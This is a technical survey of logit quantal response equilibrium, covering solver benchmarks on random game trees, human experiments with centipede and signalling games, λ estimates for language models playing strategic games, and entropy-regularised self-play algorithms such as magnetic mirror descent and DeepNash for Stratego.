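The games came from two families of trees, Type 1 with three players and Type 2 with four. In each game, players moved in turn and had the same number of actions at every information set. Payoffs were random numbers between −10 and 10. There were 20 games for each combination of depth and number of actions. A run succeeded if it brought the path parameter t below 10⁻⁴, and failed if it first reached a time or iteration limit.

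The table gives median times and failure rates for Type 1. A dash means that too many runs failed for a median.

| Depth, actions | Dilated entropy | Weighted entropy | Failures: dilated | Failures: weighted | Failures: plans |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5, 2 | 8.1 s | 8.0 s | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| 6, 2 | 34 s | 39 s | 5% | 0% | 100% |
| 7, 2 | 227 s | 574 s | 10% | 30% | 100% |
| 8, 2 | 1,753 s | – | 45% | 95% | 100% |
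| 4, 3 | 23 s | 24 s | 0% | 0% | 100% |
| 4, 4 | 195 s | 341 s | 15% | 35% | 100% |
| 4, 5 | – | – | 70% | 80% | 100% |

In the smallest setting, the program that uses plans took a median of 340 seconds, longer than the other two mainly because each iteration took roughly 26 times as long. It also needed more iterations, a median of 314 against about 200, but not enough to explain the difference. The size of the linear system can't explain it either, because this program had slightly fewer unknowns than the other two. The slower iterations fit Bland and Turocy's point that computing payoffs takes the most time.

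The sequence form delays the growth in computing time but does not prevent it. When the depth increased from 5 to 8, the dilated version's median number of iterations rose only from 194 to 306, but its time per iteration rose more than a hundredfold. These trees are not large, since a tree of depth 8 with two actions at each move has at most 256 endings.

Many of the failures at depth 8 were probably slow runs that timed out. Two of the longest reported times are exactly 1,800.1 seconds, which suggests a limit of half an hour, and the median successful time at depth 8 was close to that. Both 1,800.1-second runs are in settings with a reported failure rate of zero, so each of those settings may have had a timeout that wasn't counted as a failure. One of the two runs went through 24,138 iterations, against a median of 224 in the same setting, so some paths are evidently much harder to follow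 than others, even among games of the same size.

Type 2 trees can be much deeper:

| Depth, actions | Dilated entropy | Weighted entropy | Failures: dilated | Failures: weighted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10, 2 | 8.9 s | 8.6 s | 5% | 0% |
| 20, 2 | 49 s | 59 s | 25% | 10% |
| 30, 2 | 125 s | 170 s | 15% | 0% |
| 40, 2 | 266 s | 475 s | 15% | 15% |
| 50, 2 | 591 s | 740 s | 25% | 20% |
| 10, 4 | 44 s | 84 s | 5% | 0% |
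| 10, 6 | 137 s | 299 s | 10% | 15% |
| 10, 8 | 295 s | 501 s | 15% | 10% |

The program that uses plans failed on every Type 2 game. The dilated version was usually faster and the weighted version usually failed less often, but the differences in failure rates are small for a sample of 20 games. At depth 20, for example, one version failed five times and the other twice. Slow progress alone can't explain the failures at that depth, since the typical run finished in about a minute.

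The criterion for success was far stricter than most users of logit QRE need. In these tests λ equals exp(1/t − 1) − 1, so λ = 100 corresponds to t ≈ 0.18, while at t = 10⁻⁴ λ has more than 4,300 digits. Below t ≈ 0.0013, ordinary computer arithmetic rounds the weight on entropy to zero. The method continues to much smaller t because it also adds small mistakes to reach a perfect equilibrium, and these mistakes shrink only in proportion to t. Hou and colleagues don't report where on the path the failed runs stopped, so some may have passed every λ that matters for describing behaviour.

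### Games that move between states

In a stochastic game, players' actions affect both their current payoffs and the next state of the game. Play may go on forever, which would make the game tree infinite. Eibelshäuser and Poensgen extended the logit path to such games in 2019 with Markov quantal response equilibrium (Markov QRE), in which a player's choice probabilities depend only on the current state.

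The value of an action is its immediate payoff plus the discounted average value of the states it may lead to, and players choose among actions by applying the logit rule to these values. As in agent QRE, future values reflect the player's own later mistakes. Suppose that in each period a single player can quit for a final payoff of 5, or stay, earn 1 and face the same choice again, with future payoffs discounted by 10 per cent per period. Staying forever is worth 10. At λ = 0, the player will quit half the time in every later period, so staying now is worth only 5.9. At λ = 1, the player stays 99 per cent of the time, and staying is worth 9.6.

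The unknowns are the choice probabilities and each player's value in each state. A game with three players, ten states, and four actions per player in each state has 120 probabilities and 30 values, however long it lasts. Eibelshäuser and Poensgen showed that the limits of Markov QREs as λ grows are Markov perfect equilibria, in which each player's strategy is optimal from every state onwards. A path from uniform play leads to one of these equilibria, so predictor-corrector steps can compute it.

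### From random games to other games

Random payoffs make it easy to produce many test games of a given size. Tests on these games are good evidence of how the computation per step grows, since that depends mostly on the shape of the tree. The comparison between plans and sequences is convincing for the same reason, although it used one team's code and not Gambit's.

Tests on random games are weaker evidence about the shape of the path. Random draws will practically never produce the games used in the hardness proofs, which have circuits built into their payoffs. They will also practically never produce exact ties or symmetries, which are common in games that economists study and can make the curve split. Hou and colleagues also started each run from a random strategy profile instead of uniform play, so their failure rates don't measure how often the algorithms fail on the principal branch.

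Twenty games are too few to measure rare failures. A program that fails on one game in eight would have no failures in 20 games about 7 per cent of the time.

Bland and Turocy expect experimental games to be easier to solve than random ones. Payoffs in experimental games usually follow a simple rule, which a program can exploit when it computes the Jacobian. People can also use far fewer strategies than are available. If participants may name any whole number from 0 to 1,000, most will choose multiples of 10 or 100. But leaving out the unused numbers changes the uniform starting point, which may change the equilibrium at the end of the path.

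## Laboratory evidence from people and language models

A program can follow the principal branch to its end, but people in an experiment may never be on it. Their play might match a logit QRE at some value of λ, which would put it on the branch. In a game with several Nash equilibria, play might also settle at the equilibrium where the branch ends. Most experiments use games with a single equilibrium, so they can check only whether play is on the branch.

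### Estimating λ

McKelvey and Palfrey estimated λ by maximum likelihood, and later work has mostly done the same. For each λ, one computes the logit QRE and the probability it gives to the choices people actually made. The estimate is the λ that makes those choices most probable. If people chose action a on n(a) occasions, and the logit QRE at λ gives it probability p(a; λ), the log-likelihood is

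Σ n(a) log p(a; λ),

where the sum runs over all actions at all information sets. It is negative, and values closer to zero mean a better fit.

McKelvey and Palfrey ran a centipede game in 1992. Player 1 can take 40 cents and leave 10 for player 2, or pass. Each pass doubles both amounts and swaps them, so player 2 can then take 80 cents and leave 20. If nobody takes in four moves, player 1 gets $6.40 and player 2 gets $1.60. The last player to move does better by taking than by passing, so the other player should take one move earlier, and so on back to the start. In every Nash equilibrium, player 1 takes at the first move.

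Agent QRE follows the same steps but makes each choice noisy. At λ = 1.70 per dollar, the last mover gains $1.60 by taking and so takes with probability 1/(1 + exp(−1.70 × 1.60)) = 0.938. Passing at the third move is then worth 0.938 × 0.80 + 0.062 × 6.40 = $1.15 to player 1, while taking is worth $1.60, so player 1 takes 68 per cent of the time. Repeating the calculation for the earlier moves gives a probability of taking of 31.5 per cent at the second move and 24.6 per cent at the first.

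This λ maximizes the log-likelihood of the 760 observed decisions, at −424.9. A model that always gives each of the two moves probability 1/2 has a log-likelihood of −526.8.

### Where the model misses

*Erratum to: Quantal response equilibria for extensive form games* (McKelvey and Palfrey, 2015) gives corrected figures for this game and for a six-move version with two further doublings. The table shows how often players who reached each move chose to take.

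| Move | Four moves: observed | Agent QRE | With some who always pass | Six moves: observed | Agent QRE | With some who always pass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.1% | 24.6% | 8.5% | 0.7% | 23.6% | 2.9% |
| 2 | 38.3% | 31.5% | 31.4% | 6.5% | 25.2% | 5.7% |
| 3 | 64.4% | 68.3% | 77.9% | 21.5% | 24.0% | 8.8% |
| 4 | 75.4% | 93.8% | 93.7% | 52.7% | 47.8% | 53.5% |
| 5 | | | | 73% | 84.2% | 87.1% |
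| 6 | | | | 84.6% | 98.0% | 93.1% |
| λ | | 1.70 | 3.31 | | 0.61 | 1.33 |
| Log-likelihood | | −424.9 | −402.5 | | −534.0 | −454.4 |

(The erratum prints 52.7 per cent for the fifth move as well, but the number of players who went on to the sixth implies 73 per cent.)

Agent QRE correctly predicts that people take more often as the end approaches, but it greatly overestimates how often they take at the first move. As λ rises from zero, the predicted probability of taking at the first move falls from 50 per cent to about 23 per cent, then eventually climbs to 100. The observed rates were 7.1 and 0.7 per cent, so the players' behaviour in these games is not on the path at any λ.

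In the noisy Nash model, players follow the equilibrium with some probability and otherwise choose at random, with equal probabilities. The model fits best when players always choose at random, with log-likelihoods of −527.0 and −797.0. Klaus Zauner's model, which has normally distributed payoff shocks, fits somewhat better than agent QRE, with log-likelihoods of −418.3 and −506.4.

The best fit comes from adding a few players who always pass, about 4 per cent in the four-move game and 3 per cent in the six-move game. Other players then have a better reason to pass early, because the opponent may be one of them. This raises the log-likelihood by 22 in one game and 80 in the other, when a conventional test asks for about 2 in return for one more parameter. (The same people played repeatedly, so their decisions aren't independent and the test is too generous, but probably not by enough to matter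 here.)

McKelvey and Palfrey concluded in 1998 that agent QRE can account for behaviour previously attributed to altruism. The corrected figures support the weaker claim that noise can explain why people pass, but not how rarely they take at the start, which still requires a little apparent altruism. Adding this altruism to the model also roughly doubles the estimate of λ, so some of the apparent noise in the simpler model came from differences between people.

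### A λ that changes between games

The estimate of λ is 1.70 (range 1.54 to 1.87) in the four-move game and 0.61 (range 0.55 to 0.64) in the six-move game. If λ were a fixed trait of experimental participants, it should not drop by almost two-thirds when the game gets two moves longer.

The larger stakes are the most likely reason. The biggest prize is $6.40 in the shorter game and $25.60 in the longer one. Scaling up all payoffs has the same effect as raising λ, so the logit model predicts that players become far more accurate as the amounts grow. Real players become only somewhat more accurate. The same problem appears within each game, where the logit model predicts more taking at the last move than occurs.

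Goeree and colleagues fit both games with a version of Luce's ratio rule, in which the probability of an action is proportional to its expected payoff raised to the power λ. Doubling all payoffs leaves these probabilities unchanged. With a single λ of 1.16, the rule predicts take rates of 16, 27, 37 and 69 per cent in the four-move game, and 5, 10, 16, 27, 37 and 69 per cent in the six-move game. The log-likelihoods of these rounded figures are about −426 and −495, so the rule with one λ for both games fits better overall than the logit rule with a separate λ for each. But it predicts a take rate of 37 per cent at the third move of the four-move game, where the observed rate was 64 per cent. It also can't handle negative payoffs.

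Because λ varies with the stakes, an analyst can compute the path for a new game but can't predict where on it people's choices will fall without a rule for that variation. If a player with more at stake has a lower λ, the two players also have different values of λ. In coordination games with unequal payoffs, this difference can change which equilibrium the path reaches.

A λ estimated from one game sometimes predicts behavior in another. Goeree and colleagues describe an experiment in which two sellers choose prices between 60 and 160. Both sell at the lower of the two prices, but the seller who chose it sells one unit and the other sells only a fraction of a unit. Each wants to undercut the other, so the only Nash equilibrium is a price of 60, whatever the fraction. When the fraction was 0.2, prices averaged 69, and when it was 0.8, they averaged 121. Logit QRE predicts 78 and 128, using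 a λ of 0.12 that the experimenters had estimated earlier from a different game with people from the same subject pool. Because they could not have tuned λ to these prices, this is better evidence than most good fits.

### Can the model be wrong?

A good fit is little evidence for QRE if the payoff shocks are unrestricted, because QRE can then fit any behavior. Haile, Hortaçsu and Kosenok (2007), in *On the Empirical Content of Quantal Response Equilibrium*, show that this is true even when the shocks must be independent across a player's actions but can have different distributions, or must have the same distribution but can depend on each other.

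Suppose action b pays 1 more than action a, yet people choose a 90 per cent of the time. A model can fit these choices if the payoff to a has a shock of +1.5 with probability 0.9 and −13.5 with probability 0.1, and the payoff to b has no shock. The shock to a averages zero, and a has the higher payoff after the shock exactly 90 per cent of the time.

A slightly more complicated construction gives both actions the same shock distribution. Let b's shock be spread evenly between −6 and 6. To get a's shock, add 1.2 to b's, then subtract 12 if the result is above 6. The subtraction happens 10 per cent of the time, and in those cases b is better by a wide margin. Otherwise a's shock is larger by 1.2, just enough to make up for its lower payoff. Subtracting 12 keeps a's shock spread evenly between −6 and 6 too. The other players' behaviour affects only the expected payoffs, so the same construction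 works for every player.

Goeree and colleagues reply that nobody uses QRE this way. With independent and identically distributed (i.i.d.) shocks, a better action always gets more probability than a worse one, so the odd behaviour in these examples is impossible. In the two-player effort game, for example, no QRE with i.i.d. shocks can have both players choosing high effort 45 per cent of the time, because high effort would then be the better action and they would choose it more than half the time. They report that if a player has K actions, the i.i.d. assumption leaves at most 1/K! of the possible outcomes, or one in 24 with four actions.

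Goeree, Holt and Palfrey (2005), in *Regular Quantal Response Equilibrium*, drop the shocks and place four conditions directly on the response. Every action has positive probability, the probabilities change continuously with payoffs, raising an action's payoff raises its probability, and better actions are more likely than worse ones. Data can again contradict any model that meets these conditions.

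The two sides disagree less than it seems. Haile and colleagues accept that i.i.d. shocks have testable consequences, and say that every application they know of assumes them. They argue that the testable restrictions then come from this assumption, so a good fit is only as informative as those restrictions. A symmetric two-by-two game is a weak test because one λ has to match only one probability. In the centipede game, one λ has to match four or six take rates, which makes it a strong test, and the logit model fails to match them.

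Choice frequencies also can't show whether people err because their responses are noisy or because they misjudge each other. QRE assumes that beliefs are right on average. Friedman (2019) found that subjects in different roles of the same game had qualitatively different biases in their beliefs, even though they had all seen and played the same games. Players who faced more asymmetric payoffs seemed to reason more strategically. This is evidence against QRE's equilibrium assumption about beliefs, but not against its assumption that responses are noisy.

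### Signalling games

Testing selection requires a game with several equilibria. In a signalling game, a sender knows their own type and chooses a message, and a receiver who sees the message but not the type chooses an action. In *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990) designed six such games, each with two equilibria, one of which met a stricter standard than the other. They ran 13 sessions with students and technical staff from the Jet Propulsion Laboratory. Subjects played each game for at least ten periods with randomly changing partners and earned 25 cents a point.

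One of the games has the following payoffs, with the sender's first. The two types are equally likely.

| Message | Sender's type | Receiver plays A | Receiver plays B | Receiver plays C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0, 3 | 2, 2 | 2, 1 |
| 1 | 2 | 1, 0 | 3, 2 | 2, 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1, 2 | 2, 1 | 3, 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0, 1 | 3, 1 | 2, 6 |
| 3 | 1 | 1, 6 | 4, 1 | 2, 0 |
| 3 | 2 | 0, 0 | 4, 1 | 0, 6 |

In one sequential equilibrium, both types send message 2 and the receiver plays C, so type 1 earns 3 and type 2 earns 2. Neither type switches to message 1, because the receiver would respond with A. That response is optimal only if the receiver thinks message 1 comes from type 1 with probability at least 2/3.

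In-Koo Cho and David Kreps proposed the intuitive criterion in 1987 to rule out beliefs like this. A receiver who sees an unexpected message should assign zero probability to any type that would earn less by sending it than in the equilibrium, whichever best reply the receiver made, provided that some other type might gain. Here type 1 earns 3 in the equilibrium and could get at most 2 from message 1, while type 2 earns 2 and could get 3. So the receiver should conclude that message 1 comes from type 2, and play B. Type 2 would then send message 1, so the equilibrium fails the test. The game's other equilibrium, in which both types send message 1 and the receiver plays B, passes.

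The intuitive equilibrium accounted for 53 per cent of the subjects' outcomes in the first five periods and 68 per cent in the next five, while the other equilibrium's share fell from 13 to 3 per cent. One session continued for twenty periods, and every outcome in the last ten was the intuitive equilibrium.

Agent QRE selects the same equilibrium here, but for a different reason. When play is near the equilibrium with message 2, type 2 loses less than type 1 by sending message 1, whatever the receiver replies, so type 2 sends it by mistake more often. The receiver then has no reason to answer with A. No sequence of agent QREs can therefore converge to this equilibrium, and the path converges to the other one.

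Agent QRE also accounts for the difference in behaviour between the two types, which neither equilibrium does. In periods six to ten, type 2 sent message 1 in 90 per cent of cases and type 1 in 50 per cent. At λ = 1.5 per point, agent QRE predicts 90 and 45 per cent. It is less accurate for type 1's other choices. It predicts message 2 more than twice as often as message 3, but type 1 sent message 3 nearly twice as often as message 2.

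The two approaches can conflict if type 1 earns 2.5 instead of 0 when the receiver answers message 1 with A. The intuitive criterion still rejects the equilibrium with message 2, since 2.5 is less than 3. But type 1 now loses only 0.5 by sending message 1, while type 2 loses 1. Mistakes therefore come mostly from type 1, A is the best reply to them, and agent QREs can converge to this equilibrium. The results differ because the criterion depends on which type could gain if the receiver replied differently, while agent QRE depends on which type loses less given the reply it should expect.

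McKelvey and Palfrey compared the agent QRE selection with data from experiments by Banks and colleagues and by Jordi Brandts and Charles Holt. They report that the selection predicted patterns of behaviour in both sets of data, even where it conflicted with the intuitive criterion. This is the most direct laboratory evidence that the path selects the right equilibrium, and it is somewhat stronger because the limit has no parameter to adjust.

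This evidence is still limited, because the experiments came before the predictions and covered few games. Banks and colleagues found that no refinement did well in every game. The more refined equilibrium accounted for about two-thirds of later outcomes in two of their six games, but only a third in three others. Much of what agent QRE explains, such as the difference between the types, comes from the middle of the path and is little evidence about its end. Other theories can also lead to the same equilibrium, as level-k reasoning did in the game that Breitmoser, Tan and Zizzo studied.

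The effort game would allow a cleaner test. With two players, high effort is worth 0.1 more than low effort when the other player is equally likely to choose either, and the logit path ends with both choosing high effort. With three players, a high-effort player needs both of the others to choose high effort too, so the difference is 0.5² − 0.4 = −0.15, and the path ends with everyone choosing low effort. Both outcomes are strict equilibria in both games, so a theory that only requires equilibrium predicts no change. Goeree and colleagues expect coordination on high effort to be harder in larger groups, though one might expect this from common sense alone.

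### Equivalent trees

Agent QRE can predict different play in strategically equivalent game trees. Andrew Schotter and colleagues published experiments on such trees in 1994. McKelvey and Palfrey, who had access to Schotter's data, report that agent QRE's predictions matched some of the findings.

The predicted differences can be very large. In the earlier entry game, the entrant may usually enter or almost always stay out, depending on whether the incumbent has to commit beforehand. If play changes in the predicted direction, that is evidence against models that apply noise to plans in the reduced normal form, and against any other theory that treats equivalent trees alike. It is weaker evidence for the logit rule, because people might find one presentation easier to think through.

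### Estimates of λ for language models

Researchers have also begun to estimate λ for language models. In *Auditing Game-Theoretic Measures of Strategic Reasoning in LLMs*, Pechon-Elkins and Chun (2026) had seven models play 1,855 games against each other and against copies of themselves. The paper is interesting in large part because it corrects an earlier version of the study.

In one of the games, each player privately receives a number from 1 to 6 and claims to have that number or a higher one. Each player also sets a threshold and challenges any claim at or above it. The player with the higher claim earns 3 points. If a player challenges a bluff, the challenger gains 4 points and the bluffer loses 4. If the challenged claim is honest, the challenger loses 2 points and the other player gains 2. In the equilibrium that Pechon-Elkins and Chun computed, players always bluff with a 1 or a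 2 and are otherwise honest, so they bluff two-thirds of the time when their number is 3 or lower.

| Model | Estimated λ | 95% interval | Bluffs with numbers up to 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 1.11 | 0.93–1.31 | 11% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 0.85 | 0.73–1.00 | 29% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.77 | 0.70–0.86 | 71% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 0.62 | 0.56–0.68 | 63% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 0.53 | 0.47–0.58 | 73% |

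The paper gives no estimates for GPT-5-mini and Kimi K2 Thinking because a limit on answer length cut them off while they were still reasoning. The software recorded a default move for each empty answer, and the earlier version of the paper treated those moves as the models' strategic choices.

The λ values in this table measure how closely each model's choices follow one particular rule of thumb, so they differ from the λ of a logit QRE. In a logit QRE, players respond to how often their opponents actually challenge. The estimate here instead assumes that every model initially expects a challenge 40 per cent of the time and then updates that figure by a fixed formula. It also uses payoffs from the earlier, mistaken description of the game. Pechon-Elkins and Chun warn against reading the values as degrees of rationality.

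The logit model also predicts badly. Pechon-Elkins and Chun used 70 per cent of the games to fit several models of the decision to bluff, and tested them on the rest. For GPT-4o-mini, a constant bluff rate had an average log-likelihood of −0.363 per decision. The logit model had −0.693, the same as assuming a 50 per cent chance of bluffing at every decision. For all five language models in the table, the constant rate did about as well as, or better than, the best alternative. Claude Haiku 4.5 bluffed 50 per cent of the time with a 1, 82 per cent with a 2 and 88 per cent with a 3, although a player with a low number has more to gain from bluffing.

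In a repeated Prisoner's Dilemma, the estimate of λ was zero for every language model with usable data. An estimate of zero normally means random play, but the models cooperated about 90 per cent of the time. Defection mostly had the higher payoff in the calculation used for the estimate, and the logit rule can't give the lower-payoff action more than half the probability, so λ = 0 came closest to matching the high rate of cooperation.

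Wording also affected play when Pechon-Elkins and Chun described the bluffing game in three ways with the same payoffs. GPT-4o-mini's bluff rate was 8 per cent with one description and 67 and 65 per cent with the other two, while Claude Haiku's stayed between 58 and 59 per cent. A logit QRE depends only on payoffs and λ, so GPT-4o-mini would need a different λ for each wording, if any λ fits at all. Developers can also adjust the randomness of a model's output with a setting called temperature, which works much like 1/λ on the choice of words. All the main games used the same temperature, so the estimates can't separate a model's preferences from the effect of this setting.

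### Correlated quantal response equilibrium

*Correlated Quantal Response Equilibrium* (Zhao, Jain and Subramanian, 2026) drops logit QRE's assumption that players randomise independently. It starts from Robert Aumann's correlated equilibrium, in which a mediator draws a combination of actions and privately tells each player what to do, and nobody can gain by disobeying. The new version allows a small gain from disobeying. Each action of each player has its own limit on that gain, weighted by how often the mediator recommends the action. The prediction is the joint distribution with the highest entropy among those that respect the limits.

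There is always exactly one such distribution, because the limits define a convex set and entropy is strictly concave. It need not be a Nash equilibrium, though. With all limits at zero in the stag hunt, both hunters choose stag 43 per cent of the time, both choose hare 28 per cent, and they choose differently the remaining 29 per cent.

Zhao and colleagues fitted this model and logit QRE to twelve two-by-two games that Reinhard Selten and Thorsten Chmura had run with people. They also collected 201,600 decisions in the same games from six versions of OpenAI's GPT-5 family. The table shows the average Kullback–Leibler divergence between the data and each fitted model, which is zero for a perfect fit.

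| Players | Data sets | Correlated QRE | Logit QRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| People against people | 12 | 0.0040 | 0.0093 |
| AI against AI | 432 | 0.235 | 0.243 |
| People against AI | 144 | 0.100 | 0.089 |

Correlated QRE's advantage in the human games is less impressive than it looks. A two-by-two game has four possible outcomes, so three probabilities describe the data completely, yet correlated QRE has four adjustable limits. Logit QRE has at most one parameter per player. Zhao and colleagues measured fit on the same data they used for fitting, which favours the more flexible model. It's also unclear where correlation would come from in one-off games between language models that don't communicate.

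Zhao and colleagues built the "people against AI" data by multiplying the frequencies of human choices by those of AI choices, so no person played against a model. This method makes the two sets of choices independent by construction. Logit QRE assumes independence, and it fits these data better.

Both models fit the GPT-5 players badly. The divergence for logit QRE is about 26 times as large for them as it is for people. Their play in these games was not close to equilibrium play with human-style noise.

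Zhao and colleagues also tested seven games with three to seven actions per player. Correlated QRE fit better in 111 of 147 comparisons and logit QRE in 24, while neither was clearly better in the other 12. In a three-player game, correlated QRE fit better for all 56 combinations of models. Logit QRE did best where play was highly concentrated. In one three-action game, for example, three pairings played the only pure Nash equilibrium 98 to 99 per cent of the time, which a logit QRE with a very large λ can match almost exactly.

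Neither study tests equilibrium selection. Pechon-Elkins and Chun compared play with a single equilibrium they had computed by another method, without checking whether the game has others. Selten and Chmura's games each have only one Nash equilibrium. Where a game had several, Zhao and colleagues used whichever fit the data best as their Nash benchmark. A test would need language models to play a game with several strict equilibria, such as the effort game with two and then three players, in a setting where their choices don't depend on the wording of the rules.

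## Evidence from game-playing and learning systems

Designers of game-playing programs mostly want Nash equilibria, and many use logit QRE because entropy makes learning stable. Stratego, a board game with hidden pieces, has more than 10³³ possible piece configurations, so no program can follow the principal branch through its game tree. Programs learn such games by playing against themselves (self-play) and shifting probability towards actions that did well.

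### Why entropy stops the cycling

In the usual version of matching pennies, each player shows heads or tails, and row wins 1 from column if the coins match and loses 1 if they don't. The only equilibrium is for both to mix evenly. If row shows heads slightly too often, column shifts towards tails, row follows, column shifts back to heads, and so on.

Let a and b be row's and column's log-odds of heads. Near even play, heads is worth about b more than tails to row, and about a less than tails to column. If both adjust their log-odds in proportion to these advantages, with step size η, then

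a becomes a + ηb, and b becomes b − ηa.

Each round therefore multiplies the squared distance from equilibrium, a² + b², by 1 + η², so play spirals outwards. At η = 0.1, the squared distance grows by 1 per cent a round. Rudolph, Lichtlé and colleagues (2025), in *Reevaluating Policy Gradient Methods for Imperfect-Information Games*, warn that naive self-play can end in strategies that are as exploitable as possible.

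Adding the entropy bonus from logit QRE to each player's payoff, with weight 1/λ, pulls both log-odds towards zero. One way of including the bonus divides them by 1 + η/λ in every round, which multiplies the squared distance by (1 + η²)/(1 + η/λ)². At λ = 10 and η = 0.1 this factor is 1/1.01, so the squared distance shrinks by about 1 per cent a round, whereas without the bonus it grows by 1 per cent.

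In older algorithms the strategies cycle, so these algorithms use the average of all past strategies, which converges to an equilibrium in two-player zero-sum games. Averaging is awkward when the strategy is a neural network. With entropy regularization, the latest strategy is itself close to an equilibrium.

### Magnetic mirror descent

Sokota, D'Orazio and colleagues (2022), in *A Unified Approach to Reinforcement Learning, Quantal Response Equilibria*, turned this idea into an algorithm called magnetic mirror descent. In each round, a player with current strategy πₜ moves to the strategy π that maximises

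Σ π(a)qₜ(a) − α KL(π, ρ) − (1/η) KL(π, πₜ).

Here qₜ(a) is the value of action a against the opponent's current strategy, and KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one distribution is from another. One penalty keeps the player near a reference strategy ρ, called the magnet. The other keeps each update small. The solution is

πₜ₊₁(a) ∝ [πₜ(a) ρ(a)^(αη) exp(ηqₜ(a))]^(1/(1 + αη)).

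When the strategy stops changing, πₜ cancels, leaving π(a) ∝ ρ(a) exp(q(a)/α). This is the logit rule with λ = 1/α if the magnet ρ is uniform, and otherwise the rule Hou uses to start the path away from uniform play.

For a two-player zero-sum payoff table, let L be the largest payoff in absolute value. If η is at most α/L², each round multiplies the divergence between the QRE and the players' current strategies by at most 1/(1 + ηα). In matching pennies with η = α = 0.1, this bound equals the factor of 1/1.01 found above, so it can't be improved in that case.

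The theorem also guarantees only slower convergence when λ is high. At the largest step size it allows, the factor is 1/(1 + 1/(λL)²), so the number of rounds needed grows with the square of λ. With L = 1 and λ = 100, the guaranteed improvement is only 0.01 per cent a round.

The same guarantee covers game trees if players update their realization plans and measure distance with dilated entropy. The limit is then the QRE with noise over plans. A simpler version runs the update separately at each information set, and its fixed points are agent QREs. There is no convergence proof for this version.

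Sokota and colleagues tested both versions on Kuhn poker (54 nonterminal positions), a small hidden-move version of Hex (471), Liar's Dice with four-sided dice (8,176) and Leduc poker (9,300). In the two smaller games, they compared the plan-based version with Gambit's solution, and the difference fell exponentially. Gambit had difficulty with the two larger games, so they measured how much players could still gain by changing strategy in the game with entropy bonuses. This gain also fell exponentially. The version for agent QRE also converged in all four games.

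### From logit play to Nash equilibrium

With a fixed λ and a uniform magnet, the algorithm generally doesn't reach a Nash equilibrium. One remedy is to raise λ during training while reducing the step size, and another is to keep λ fixed and let the magnet follow the current strategy with a lag. If the magnet and the strategy settle at the same point, then π(a) ∝ π(a) exp(λq(a)), so every action in use has the same value. An unused action can't have a higher value, or its probability would have grown, so the players have reached a Nash equilibrium at a finite λ.

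Both methods performed about as well as or better than counterfactual regret minimisation (CFR), a standard algorithm for poker. CFR+, an improved version of CFR, did best. In Leduc poker, magnetic mirror descent needed fewer than 1,000 iterations to reach an accuracy that an earlier regularised method reached after 200,000. But the theorem covers only a fixed λ and magnet, and *NashDreamer* (2026) reports that its authors know of no convergence results for either variant.

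The two methods can also select different equilibria. Raising λ in a two-player zero-sum game selects the Nash equilibrium with the highest total entropy, and the proof is short. Let (x, y) be the QRE at some λ, (x*, y*) any Nash equilibrium, and u what the first player wins. With the entropy bonus included, neither player gains by switching to their part of the Nash equilibrium:

u(x, y) + H(x)/λ ≥ u(x*, y) + H(x*)/λ,

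−u(x, y) + H(y)/λ ≥ −u(x, y*) + H(y*)/λ.

Since x* guarantees at least the value of the game and y* concedes at most that value, u(x*, y) ≥ u(x, y*). Adding the two lines therefore gives H(x) + H(y) ≥ H(x*) + H(y*). This holds at every λ, so it holds in the limit.

A trailing magnet needn't lead to the equilibrium reached by raising λ. Suppose row earns 0 whenever column plays L, but earns 2 from A and 1 from B when column plays R, and column loses whatever row wins. In equilibrium, column always plays L and row may mix in any proportion. As λ rises, row's QRE strategy approaches an even mix. If λ instead stays at 1 and each QRE becomes the magnet for the next, row ends up playing A about 56 per cent of the time, because the magnet preserves the advantage A had while column still sometimes played R. This difference usually matters little to designers of programs for zero-sum games, since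 all equilibria of such a game have the same value, but it means their results provide little evidence about logit selection.

### Policy gradients on larger games

Sokota and colleagues (2022) also ran tests with neural networks, in which magnetic mirror descent clearly beat proximal policy optimisation (PPO), a widely used learning algorithm that also limits the size of each update. However, PPO ran with its default settings.

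Rudolph and colleagues repeated the comparison with tuned settings and five games that have between 6 and 27 million information sets. They wrote programs to compute exploitability exactly. Exploitability is the average amount that a best-responding opponent wins when playing each side half the time, and it is zero at a Nash equilibrium. In about 7,000 training runs, PPO, magnetic mirror descent and a third policy-gradient method performed about equally well. Algorithms built on best responses or regret, and the one behind the Stratego program DeepNash, did not beat them and mostly did much worse.

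The default entropy weight for all three policy-gradient methods came from the 2022 work and was higher than usual for problems with a single decision-maker. This suggests that using enough entropy matters more than the exact update rule, although tuning also changed other settings.

With a fixed entropy weight, these methods target a logit equilibrium, so *NashDreamer* notes that their exploitability can't fall to zero. They still outperformed a method designed to reach Nash equilibrium. However, each run lasted only 10 million steps, when incomplete learning probably caused more error than the entropy did, so longer training could change the ranking. Four of the five games are also closely related, since they are hidden-move versions of tic-tac-toe and Hex.

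*A Policy-Gradient Approach to Solving Imperfect-Information Games with Best-Iterate Convergence* (Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar, 2024) gives the first proof that a policy-gradient method approaches a regularised equilibrium in zero-sum game trees. "Best-iterate" means that the best strategy produced during the run gets close to the equilibrium, but the last one may not.

### Stratego

DeepNash, a Stratego program from 2022, learns with a penalty for departing from a reference strategy. After each stage of training, its latest strategy becomes the new reference. This is an example of a trailing magnet, and the target is a Nash equilibrium. The newsletter article *Stratego Master* reports that DeepNash won 97.1 per cent of 800 games against the strongest Stratego programs and 84 per cent against human experts on the Gravon website, where it ranked third.

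DeepMind (2022) says that DeepNash's play converges to a Nash equilibrium. This is a claim about the method rather than a measurement, because nobody can compute exploitability in a game this large. At the 2023 world championship, DeepNash won 19 demonstration games and lost 9. It lost to most of the highest-ranked players it met.

Sokota, Vinitsky and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Decision Making for Games of Imperfect Information*, describe Ataraxos, a Stratego program that beat the best human players. It won 15 games, drew 4 and lost 1 against Pim Niemeijer, whom they describe as the most decorated Stratego player of all time. Training cost less than $8,000, compared with the $3 million to $4.5 million they estimate for DeepNash.

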